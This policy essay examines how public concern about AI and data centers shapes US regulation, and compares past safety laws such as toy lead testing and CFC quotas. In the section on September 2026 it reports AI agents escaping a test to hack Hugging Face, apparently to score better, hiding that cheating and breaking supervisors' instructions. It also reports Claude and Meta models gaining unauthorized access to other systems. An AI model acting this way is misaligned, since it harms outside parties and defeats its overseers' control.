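Gallup surveyed Americans about AI safety well before the election, from April 25 to May 5, 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals*. Gallup worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American competitiveness in technology. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Support for keeping the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans and independents.

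This is strong evidence that people support regulation in general, because Gallup mentioned a drawback in the question. But the question combined safety with data security, so a person worried about stolen medical records would choose the same answer as one worried about bioweapons. Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep, but it did ask about testing. 72% said that independent experts should test AI systems before release, compared with 48% who named the government and 37% who named the companies.

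People were less sure who should write the rules. The government was acceptable to 54% and companies working together to 53%, so some must have chosen both. Only 16% would let each company write its own rules. The support for rules written jointly by companies gives some reason to doubt that voters will guard against regulatory capture.

Other polls found support for stricter measures. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety was proven. At least a third must have supported both, although a pause would stop the development that the other option would regulate. Many respondents may simply have wanted caution.

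Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* describes an earlier poll about a policy closer to licensing. In that poll, 73% favored both safety standards and approval by a government board before release, 7% favored no regulation of developers, and 20% were unsure. The poll had no option for people who wanted standards without an approval board.

None of these results shows what voters think about exempting small developers or charging them lower audit fees, though those details largely determine whether a safety law protects incumbents. Public support may help pass a law, but legislators and lobbyists will settle the details with little guidance from the polls.

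### What concern has produced

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Republican Senator Shelley Moore Capito and others introduced in September 2026, has gone further than any other federal bill on data center costs. Crowell & Moring explains that it would change how the federal government issues permits and direct the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to protect electricity customers from costs related to data centers' power use and transmission. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on November 9 to advance the bill, but had not yet voted on final passage when Crowell & Moring wrote on November 18.

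Cities can act faster because they control land use and sometimes own the power company. Axios' *Seattle data center ban mirrors wider AI backlash* reports that Seattle passed a one-year moratorium after four companies asked its public utility about building five large data centers. The city then approved higher electricity rates for new data centers, which will take effect when the moratorium ends.

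The table lists some of the main measures and their status in late November 2026.

| What it governs | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Power costs | Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act: changes to permitting and protection for electricity customers | Proposed; Senate voted to advance it |
| Power costs | No Harm Data Centers Act: data centers pay for the power and infrastructure they need | Proposed |
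| Power costs | Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act: tax benefits depend on meeting efficiency standards | Proposed |
| Power costs | Seattle's higher rates for new data centers | Passed; not yet in force |
| Land use | Senator Sanders's national moratorium | Proposed |
| Land use | Seventeen full or partial local bans approved on November 3 | Passed |
| Land use | Seattle's one-year moratorium | In force |
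| Land use | New York's pause on state permits for large data centers | In force |
| Dangerous models | FRONTIER Act: audits, incident reports and emergency powers | Proposed |
| Dangerous models | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed |
| Dangerous models | New York's AI safety law | Passed |
| Dangerous models | California's transparency law for frontier developers | In force |
| Dangerous models | Trump's order on sharing models with the government before release | In force, but voluntary |

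Anger about data centers has changed land use most, largely because towns can act without a Senate vote. The two state laws on AI models are important, but neither should be credited to the backlash of 2026, because California passed its law in 2025 and New York passed its law before its data center pause. The only federal measure on models in force is an order that developers do not have to follow.

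The Senate bill also shows how Congress could satisfy voters without slowing AI. If its permitting changes sped up construction, the law could hold down household bills and increase the supply of compute. That would address a real complaint, but it would not reduce the danger from advanced models and might slightly increase it.

### Has concern about costs become support for safety rules?

The best direct evidence on whether anger about data centers turns people into supporters of AI regulation comes from Annenberg. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points between its spring and summer surveys, but the share who said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI stayed at 68%. If the anger were creating new supporters, that share should probably have risen too. The evidence isn't conclusive, since four months is a short time and people who already wanted regulation may have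 come to want it more. CBS News also found a link between voters' views of AI and of data centers, but it's unclear from that link which view came first.

Signs of a connection are clearer among politicians. William Lawrence won a House seat in Michigan after campaigning mainly against local data centers, and also called for a pause in AI development. Michigan's new senator, Abdul El-Sayed, proposed an independent AI safety agency and a ban on superintelligence. According to Lau and colleagues, members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, which already has more than two dozen members. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build new models, though her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes.

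So far, concern about costs has helped to elect some people who want safety rules and has made AI harder for Congress to ignore. It has not yet produced a binding federal rule on models, and there is little sign that it has increased public demand for one, which was already high in 2025. The election may have changed how many legislators think they will lose votes by ignoring that demand.

Votes in the next Congress should make it clearer whether anger about costs builds support for mandatory testing of frontier models. If most of the senators who voted to advance the electricity bill also support testing, that anger may have helped, especially if some of them had opposed testing before the election. Some senators would support testing anyway, so comparing states with many data center ads to similar states with few would be more convincing.

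Survey experiments could test the connection sooner. Researchers could tell a random half of their sample that data centers will have to pay all of their own power costs, then ask everyone how much a candidate's position on testing AI models would affect their vote. If the people who heard about the concession cared less about testing, a deal on electricity would probably weaken the movement for safety rules. Another experiment could ask people to choose between imaginary candidates whose positions on electricity bills, data centers and model testing varied independently. That would measure how much each issue affects people's choices, which the NBC question could not do. Researchers could also vary who writes the safety standard and whether startups are exempt, to find out whether voters would be less likely to choose a candidate who supported a law that favored the largest companies.

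## How news coverage of AI dangers shapes legislation

Annenberg's surveys found no increase in demand for AI regulation, but they ended on July 19, 2026. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into another company. In September, a researcher left Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone, and two members of Congress introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The sponsors had announced the bill before the researcher's warning, so the warning did not prompt it.

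### Four accounts of public alarm

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), by Roger Kasperson and seven colleagues, tries to explain why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes cause a huge public reaction. It describes news of a hazard as a signal that passes through "stations" such as scientists, reporters, officials and activist groups. Each station can strengthen or weaken the signal, depending on how much information there is, whether people dispute it, how dramatic it is and what it symbolizes. The public's reaction then has further effects, including lawsuits, lost sales and new regulation, and these can spread to firms uninvolved in the original event. For AI, this predicts that an incident's political effect will depend less on the damage than on what people think the incident reveals about future systems. Developers with clean records may also lose sales or face new rules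 after a rival's accident.

People judge a danger partly by how easily they can think of examples. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein argued that this habit can set off a cascade, in which each person who voices a fear makes it easier for others to call to mind and so more believable. Some people join in because they treat other people's worry as information, and others because they don't want to seem callous. "Availability entrepreneurs" try to start these cascades, for selfish or public-spirited reasons. If this theory is right, demand for AI rules should jump after a vivid story, exceed what the evidence supports and focus on the danger in that story. Legislators may also overestimate support for a strict law, because doubters keep quiet.

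Anthony Downs's essay *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) describes a five-stage cycle in which this kind of excitement fades. At first only experts worry about a problem. Then an event alarms the public, which hopes for a quick solution. People gradually realize what they would have to give up to solve the problem, lose interest, and finally pay it only occasional attention. Agencies created at the height of the alarm usually keep operating. If Downs is right, support for pausing AI will weaken once people see what they would give up, but a regulator set up in the meantime will remain. He thought concern about the environment would fade more slowly than most because pollution is visible and people can blame a small group for it. Data centers are also visible, and people can blame a small group for them, but a model's dangerous capabilities are much harder to see.

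In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon described three mostly independent "streams" to explain which proposals succeed. Crises and statistics bring problems to officials' attention, specialists work on proposals for years whether or not anyone in power is interested, and elections and the public mood determine what politicians will consider. When the three come together, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly, and people who have been waiting attach their proposals to the current problem. The AI rules most likely to pass after an incident would therefore be those already written when it happened, even if they don't fit the incident very well.

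### The order of events in September

In July 2026, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents in a safety test reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to do better on the test. They exchanged tens of thousands of messages and, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), tried to hide their cheating.

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3. The press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes some of the agents' messages. It also quotes promises by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop development if their safeguards fell behind, and accuses the companies of doing little to back them up. Yew and Judge worried that voluntary policies like these would delay binding rules, but in this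 case the sponsors used them to argue for binding rules.

The release groups the Hugging Face break-in with incidents at Anthropic and Meta. This looks like the spread of blame that Kasperson and colleagues predicted, although both companies had failures of their own. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems, and that a Meta model hacked another company after a testing mistake gave it internet access.

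Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reproduces much of his thread on X. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and said that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He was more specific about timing in interviews with CNN, The Wall Street Journal and WIRED, telling CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction and that he feared a future system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

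Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported the next morning that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, had publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

This exchange partly reverses the pattern Kuran and Sunstein worried about. Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. If he is right, social pressure had kept them from voicing their fear, and his post may have made it easier for colleagues to say what they already thought. A cascade can therefore give the public better information about what experts believe, though those beliefs may still be wrong.

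The number of people the thread reached is uncertain. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report from September 10, says that 100 million people saw his posts. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports more than 125 million views, and Erick Erickson's Townhall column reports 165 million. View counts can include the same user several times, and many of these users were not American voters.

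| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 25 | Sanders introduces his data center moratorium bill |
| June 2 | Date of a draft House bill with a section on frontier AI |
| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face |
| September 3 | Sanders and Casar announce the superintelligence ban and publish a summary |
| September 8 | Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| September 23 | Sanders introduces the ban in the Senate |
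| September 24 | Casar introduces it in the House |

Sanders announced the bill five days before Coxon's post and introduced it 15 days after, not "within days" of the post, as Erickson writes. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank in Washington, had condemned the proposal on September 3, arguing that a ban would hold back medicine and make life less affordable. Opponents were pointing out the bill's drawbacks before most of the public had heard of it, although Downs placed the recognition of such drawbacks in a later stage of his cycle.

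Coxon's post cannot have caused the bill's main provisions, because the September 3 announcement already included the permanent ban, the pause, the new agency and prison sentences of up to 20 years. The post might have made the final version stricter, but the definition of superintelligence became narrower. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* first covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their September 23 release, reposted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. The later release puts more emphasis on AI that develops new AI, which Coxon had also warned about, but the sponsors could have taken that idea from many other sources.

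The Hugging Face incident is a more likely cause, since it happened first and the sponsors cited it. But Sanders wanted to restrict AI before July. He had already demanded federal approval of AI products in March, in *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (Sanders, 2026). The incident may have affected when he acted and what he emphasized. His explanation doesn't show whether it did, because politicians promoting a bill usually cite the most striking recent example.

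Coxon is more likely to have affected how people received the bill. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* discusses his warning alongside it but doesn't claim that one led to the other. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer. They may have felt freer to speak after Coxon and Hubinger had, or they may have agreed to help before September 8. By late September, people had other reasons to pay attention. Amodei had called for slower development, midterm campaigns were under way, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) notes that the Chinese president was visiting Washington that week.

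### What the bill would do to the leading firms

The bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced AI development until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that had not yet been released. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that after the pause, companies would need government authorization to develop or distribute such models and separate approval to deploy them. A company that broke the law could lose its assets or face a "corporate death penalty", in which the government would force it to dissolve.

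These rules would restrain OpenAI and Anthropic far more than anything they have asked for. The pause would also partly protect their position, because they could presumably keep selling models already on the market, while a new laboratory could not train a competing model above the threshold. But OpenAI and Anthropic could not improve their models either. Read literally, the ban on modification might even stop a developer from fixing a dangerous flaw in a released model, unless the bill makes an exception.

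Erickson predicts that in an approval process based on model size, "Anthropic clears the threshold and startups do not." Most startups would see the opposite effect, because a company whose models stay below the threshold would not need approval. His prediction is more plausible for the few startups that want to train frontier models themselves. They would have to satisfy a new department before they had any revenue, while the leading companies could fund the wait with sales of their older models.

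Some safety advocates were also cautious. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that his group wanted "a more measured approach". His response is weak evidence against the idea that the whole safety movement raised the alarm to pass this bill.

### Did donors linked to Anthropic organize the alarm?

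In a column written mostly by Claude, Erickson argues that they did, but his factual claims need checking. He says that the people behind the first three accounts to spread Coxon's post run groups funded through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs donations by Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. He also says that Coxon received a scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, the foundation of another Anthropic investor, Dustin Moskovitz. These funding claims rest on the column alone, and Erickson doesn't name the three accounts. The fund publishes its grants, so anyone who knew which groups he meant could check the first claim.

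He wrongly claims that Moskovitz led Anthropic's Series A, its first large round of funding. In its May 2021 announcement, the company named Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz as one of several other participants. Both men have invested in Anthropic and given money to AI safety causes, so the error doesn't invalidate his argument, but it suggests nobody checked the details carefully.

Even if the funding claims are accurate, they don't show that donors organized anything. People who fear advanced AI give money to groups that share their fear, and those groups will naturally pass on a warning from a former Anthropic researcher. Better evidence would be a payment for reposts, an instruction to grantees, or a message showing that a donor knew about the resignation in advance.

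Erickson's other evidence is weaker. He says The Wall Street Journal published its exclusive 18 minutes before Coxon posted. If so, Coxon had planned the announcement with a reporter, as people who leave a job to give a public warning often do. Erickson also cites a sample of 3,500 accounts that reposted the thread, 76% of them foreign. Most of X's users live outside the United States, so an ordinary viral post could easily have a similar share of foreign reposts.

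Coxon anticipated part of the accusation by writing in his thread that the danger was "not a marketing stunt". According to Mint, he later told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees must stay for six before they receive any stock. Erickson uses the same four months to suggest that Coxon hardly knew the company. The short stay makes him a weaker witness about Anthropic, but less so about the industry, since he had worked at the two companies for three years in total. Leaving without stock removes one reason to exaggerate, but a large audience can be valuable to someone who wants a career in advocacy.

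Coxon's criticism is hard to reconcile with the view that Anthropic benefited. He called the company irresponsible shortly before it planned to sell shares to the public, and Erickson himself notes a report that the company would list the backlash against AI as a risk to investors. But Coxon was gentler with Anthropic than with OpenAI, saying that Anthropic understood the stakes and that he had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors. Talk of superhuman machines may also attract investors, and Axios mentions critics who regard such warnings as another form of hype.

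Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action is a much better-documented example of AI money supporting regulation. It shows that the company pays to influence the debate, and that evidence doesn't depend on guesses about who shared a post.

People who play down the danger have interests too. A second Townhall article argues that large AI companies exaggerated the Hugging Face incident to win regulation that would hurt open models. It relies on the founders of two smaller AI companies, which stricter rules might burden. One of them, Akhil Verghese, says that the models did "exactly what they were told to do" and that OpenAI failed to contain them. He is right that the models did not rebel, but a system that breaks into another company while pursuing an ordinary goal is one of the things safety advocates fear most. Axios also reports that the agents acknowledged to one another that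 they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

The article's account of OpenAI's conduct is also inconsistent. It says engineers recognized what was happening and let the test continue, then quotes the other founder, Abhi Kumar, as saying that nobody was watching. Sanders's office says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Kumar may have been talking about a different incident, because he describes an agent with a spreadsheet task, while the article says the models were working on a cybersecurity task.

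The same scrutiny should apply to advertising. Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, announced a $10 million campaign in November 2025 for a single federal approach to AI. The network's main backers invest in AI companies or help run them, the sort of connection that Erickson finds suspicious in Tallinn and Moskovitz. Viewers are also less likely to learn who paid, because the money comes through the nonprofit. This does not prove that the advertisements are false or that they work. The network's money did not stop data centers from becoming an issue in the midterms.

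### Experiments on messages about AI risk

Critics often say that stories about AI causing human extinction distract people from the harm AI does now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), using three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines about catastrophic risks, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

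Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophic risks but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more overall. This is good evidence that people don't simply trade one worry for the other. It should also reassure safety advocates who fear that talking about extinction will alienate potential allies who care about jobs or discrimination.

But a legislature can be distracted even if voters are not, because a committee that spends a month on superintelligence has a month less for discrimination in hiring. Reading headlines in a survey is also different from following weeks of coverage in which politicians and companies argue over what an event means. The experiments therefore can't show how much difference the September news made.

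Worry also does not automatically lead to support for a safety rule. Someone who becomes more afraid of superintelligence might want mandatory audits, a complete pause or a faster American program to get there before China. President Trump drew the last conclusion when he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and promised to encourage the technology. Coxon warned that companies cited exaggerated fears of OpenAI and China to justify moving faster.

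Kuran and Sunstein would want to know whether alarming stories increase support only for rules that address the danger or for any rule that sounds tough. Experiments could test this by giving some participants a story about the Hugging Face break-in, then asking all participants whether they support a rule that would address it, such as requiring secure testing environments, and one that would not, such as requiring labels on AI-generated images. If the story raised support for both rules equally, legislators would have good reason to distrust a surge in demand for regulation.

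### Who has a bill ready?

Some members of Congress had been preparing for years by the time the public became alarmed. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 14, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). One was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 to create a federal testing program for advanced AI. The bill defines an advanced system mainly as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the superintelligence bill. A draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) included a title on frontier AI by June 2, more than a month before the break-in.

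A short period of attention favors bills like these because writing a law takes time. Sponsors have to define which systems it covers, choose an agency, set penalties and persuade colleagues. Sanders and Casar took 20 days to turn a summary into a formal bill, even though they had started work before the announcement. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in September ten House members from both parties asked House leaders to speed up pending AI bills, citing agents that had escaped their test environments. Kingdon would have expected members who wanted a quick response to turn to existing proposals, but none of the main federal bills on frontier models had become law by late November.

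Large companies that prepare in advance have more time to shape a bill's details, as R Street fears, and public alarm may then lead legislators to pass the bill before anyone examines it again. But well-funded advocates can also prepare, as can senators who distrust the industry, such as Hawley and Blumenthal. The people least likely to have a draft ready are founders of new companies, academic groups that publish models, and residents who organized against a data center a month earlier.

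A bill prepared in advance can still be better for entrants than one written in a hurry, because its drafters have had time to consult small developers and add exemptions or lower fees for them. A legislator who wants to look tough within a week is more likely to copy one of the uniform rules that Yandle described, which make no allowance for small firms.

Companies that oppose binding rules have a different advantage if public attention fades as Downs predicted, because they only need to delay a vote until it does. They can also offer voluntary commitments in the meantime. Six technology companies signed the White House accord 21 days after Coxon's post, while the superintelligence bill was still in committee.

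If a bill fails during one burst of news coverage, its sponsors can have it ready for the next. Sanders and Casar can reintroduce the superintelligence ban when the new Congress opens in January 2027. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original House sponsors, has asked Democrats to put a pause and a ban at the top of their agenda from the first day. Sanders and Casar had to write their September bill while the news was still developing, but in January they will already have a text, including any changes that companies, safety groups or startups have persuaded them to make.

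## Who gained from earlier rules made after public alarm

Congress has not passed a federal law on frontier models, so nobody can yet measure whom one would help. Older safety laws provide some evidence. Large firms supported some and fought others, and at least one won a valuable exception in a law that its own failures had helped bring about.

### What companies tell Congress they want

Stigler's theory implies that established firms will often ask for regulation. Macedoni and Weinberger (2024), in *Lobbying for Regulations*, looked for such requests in the reports that American lobbyists have to file. From about 2.3 million reports filed between 1999 and 2020, they kept the 127,850 that dealt with regulatory subjects, such as environmental law and product standards, and that they could match to a publicly listed company.

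The reports often name a bill without giving the company's position on it, and searching for words like "support" can mislead. One company wrote "support" next to a resolution that would have overturned an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finding on greenhouse gases, so it was opposing regulation. Macedoni and Weinberger therefore read 3,086 reports themselves and used their judgments to train two statistical classifiers, which then sorted the whole set.

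| Method | For stricter rules | Against | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read by hand | 1,434 | 387 | 79% |
| First classifier (logistic regression) | 33,203 | 1,086 | 97% |
| Second classifier (support vector machine) | 32,265 | 1,152 | 97% |

These shares almost certainly overstate how much companies like regulation. Neither classifier could find a position in nearly three-quarters of the reports, and a company may be more willing to write "support" than "oppose" in a public document. The jump from 79% to 97% suggests that the classifiers may also have overused the more common label. Every position the method found for ExxonMobil favored stricter rules, which is hard to believe even though the company has backed some methane rules. *Companies don't always oppose regulation*, a summary of the research by klementoninvesting, puts the share in favor at about two-thirds, which doesn't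 match any of the 2024 figures and may come from a later version.

Counting reports also gives a brief mention the same weight as an expensive campaign. Leippold, Sautner and Yu (2026), in *Corporate Climate Lobbying*, measured spending instead and found that listed American firms spent an average of $267,000 a year lobbying against climate policy and $195,000 lobbying for it. Their study covers only climate policy, but it is a good reason not to conclude that businesses generally want stricter rules.

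The link with size is more relevant to AI. Macedoni and Weinberger found that companies with higher sales, more employees or a larger market share were more likely to support strict rules. In the 2024 version, among companies in the same sector and year, one with ten times the sales of another was only about 0.3 percentage points more likely to be in favor. An extra ten percentage points of market share added roughly 1.6 to 2.4 points, depending on the classifier.

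In the revised paper, *Lobbying for Regulations* (2026), Macedoni and Weinberger use large language models to classify more than 20,000 reports. They say in ProMarket that among companies with the same amount of capital, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of sales raises the likelihood of support by 12 points. The result has the same direction in both versions, but its size evidently depends a great deal on the method.

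Their explanation is a mathematical model of raising rivals' costs, in which a rule can add to a firm's fixed costs, its cost per unit, or both. Higher fixed costs drive the least productive firms out of business, and a large survivor can gain more from this than it spends on compliance, especially in a concentrated industry. If a rule raises only the cost per unit, no firm in the model has a reason to lobby for it.

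Companies with a lot of debt or with equipment that is hard to convert were more likely to oppose strict rules, because adapting would cost them more. By the same logic, a cloud company with billions of dollars in data centers might resist a rule that required rebuilding them, while a developer that rents its compute might accept it.

The study is weak evidence about startups, since the average company in the sample had $19 billion in annual sales. It also leaves out trade associations, which Wei and colleagues found often lobby against rules their members praise. Because the study shows who supported strict rules rather than who benefited from them, individual laws are better evidence of who gained.

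### Lead paint and the toy industry

In 2007, several dozen companies recalled toys, many because of lead, which can cause irreversible brain damage. Mattel, the largest American toymaker, and its subsidiary Fisher-Price issued six of the recalls, which covered more than 2 million toys, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Third-party safety tests not required for Mattel*. Congress responded in August 2008 with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act. The law set strict limits on lead and on phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic. It also made companies of every size pay independent laboratories to test products for children aged 12 and under.

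Toys then became safer, at least with regard to lead. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's press release *Global System of Toy Safety Works to Keep Kids Safe* (2013) reports 172 toy recalls in fiscal year 2008, including 19 for lead, and 31 in fiscal year 2013, none for lead. Over five years, the commission and customs officers also stopped more than 9.8 million toys that broke the rules.

The law was probably not the only reason recalls fell. Gift Shop Magazine's *Toy Recalls Drop 46 Percent* reports that recalls had already fallen from 138 in 2007 to 74 in 2008, before most of the new requirements could have had much effect. (The commission's higher figure for 2008 may include recalls from late 2007, because its fiscal year starts in October.) After the scandal, toymakers had good reason to check their paint even without a law. The recall figures also can't separate the effect of the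 lead limits from that of the independent testing that small companies found so expensive.

A safety test costs the same however many toys a company sells, so a $2,000 test would add $20 to the cost of each toy for a workshop that makes 100, but only two cents for a factory that makes 100,000. One maker of wooden toys, with about 1,000 products, expected to pay $1 million for each round of tests. An importer stopped bringing in a handmade German doll that would have cost $2,350 to test. Both examples come from *Regulatory Flexibility Act Review of Testing and Labeling Regulations*, a 2021 review by staff at the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Staff also heard that small suppliers of custom cribs had left the market.

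Mattel got permission to do much of the required testing itself. The law let the commission approve a manufacturer's own laboratory if it was "firewalled", meaning protected against pressure from the rest of the company. Claims Journal (2009) reports that Mattel pushed hard for this exception, and *Plastic Politics*, from the libertarian magazine Reason, says the company spent $1 million lobbying for it. In 2009, seven Mattel laboratories in Mexico, China, Malaysia, Indonesia and California became the first that the commission approved under this exception.

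*Accreditation of Seven Laboratories As "Firewalled" Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies* (Ewell, 2009) explains that a firewalled laboratory qualified for the exception only if it protected children at least as well as an independent one and its employees could report pressure to the commission confidentially. Four senior officials examined Mattel's training records, manuals and organization charts and unanimously recommended approval. These documents could show that Mattel had sensible rules, but not that an employee would be willing to fail a profitable toy before Christmas.

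Mattel said that having experts a few feet from its production lines let it test more than any other toy company. That may well be true, and neither Mattel nor Fisher-Price had another lead recall between 2007 and the approvals. But the Handmade Toy Alliance, which represents small makers, complained that only very large manufacturers could meet the conditions for a firewalled laboratory. The commission approved two more Mattel laboratories in April 2010. Kerr (2010) reported in *Mattel can use own labs for safety tests* that smaller companies were struggling with the cost of testing at the time.

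Relief for small companies came in stages. In 2009, the commission decided that materials such as wood and most fabrics did not need lead tests, because they don't contain lead above the legal limit. Federal Register's *Alternative Testing Requirements for Small Batch Manufacturers* (2011) explains that the commission could do little specifically for small firms, since the law covered every manufacturer regardless of size. In August 2011, Congress let companies with no more than $1 million in annual revenue skip some independent tests for products they made in batches of up to 7,500 a year, according to CPSC's *Small Batch Manufacturer's Registry Information*. These companies still had to use an outside laboratory to test for certain hazards, including small parts that a toddler could choke on.

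Another rule from 2011 let companies rely on their suppliers' tests. If a paint supplier had already tested a batch of paint, the toymaker did not have to test it again on every toy. The wooden-toy maker that had expected to pay $1 million used this rule to cut its testing costs to about $50,000. It still dropped many products that sold in small numbers because testing them cost too much.

About 2,300 businesses were registered for the small-batch exemption in 2019. The 2021 review found that testing was still a significant burden for many small firms, often because they had too much revenue to qualify for the exemption. It also found that the vast majority of toy companies were still small. So the law didn't leave Mattel with the industry to itself, though a count of surviving firms excludes those that closed or never opened.

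By this reference's test, the lead limits were a good rule. They restrained Mattel as much as anyone, and a small workshop could meet them by buying safe paint. The original testing requirement was much worse. As the later exemptions for wood and tested paint show, Congress could have had nearly the same protection at a lower cost to small makers.

### Ozone and the value of a production quota

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses continued to grow. British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required developed countries to halve their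 use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required a complete phase-out.

DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, opposed further regulation for years. It had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely gave up, because they would cost more and customers had no reason to buy them. In 1986, it came out in favor of international limits, which would also bind its foreign competitors and create a market for the substitutes. In early March 1988, its chairman still refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. Later that month, an international scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was thinning beyond Antarctica, and DuPont promised to phase out CFCs.

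In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) interpret DuPont's behavior as a strategy to profit from regulation. The timing of DuPont's promise suggests that the science also mattered. DuPont probably changed its mind for both reasons, though the effect on the ozone layer would have been about the same whichever mattered more.

The United States carried out the Montreal Protocol by giving CFC producers and importers tradable allowances based on how much they had produced or imported in 1986. A newcomer would have had to buy allowances from an existing firm. This grandfathering was potentially worth billions of dollars, because cutting supply raises the price while each pound costs about the same to make. The companies responsible for the ozone problem could therefore have earned more per pound while selling less.

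Congress took back part of this windfall with a tax that began in 1990 at $1.37 per pound for the most common CFCs. Suppose the quota pushed the price from 70 cents to $2.20. Producers would earn an extra $1.50 on each pound, and the tax would take all but 13 cents of it. The price need not rise further, because the quota already limits supply and buyers will not pay more just because the seller owes tax. But if the tax were larger than the windfall, the price would rise and people would use less than the quota allows.

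The rule worked well as a safety measure. Developed countries had ended nearly all CFC production by 1996. The United Nations-backed *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) projects that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

Its effect on competition is harder to judge. Nobody needed new firms to start making CFCs, so closing that market did no lasting harm. The market for substitutes mattered more, and DuPont's research and existing customers gave it an advantage there. But it had to compete with other large chemical companies, such as Britain's ICI, and refrigerator makers in some countries switched to hydrocarbons, which no chemical company could monopolize.

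Some of the substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. When the United States began to phase them down under a 2020 law, it again gave away most of the allowances based on past activity. This time the EPA set some aside for new entrants, but Congress did not add a tax like the one on CFCs.

### European data protection and the web's suppliers

The European Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in January 2012. The following year, Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance alarmed many Europeans and gave the bill's supporters a powerful argument. This fits the pattern Kingdon described, in which a crisis helps a proposal that already exists. The GDPR took effect on May 25, 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and those that commit serious violations can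 be fined up to 4% of their worldwide revenue.

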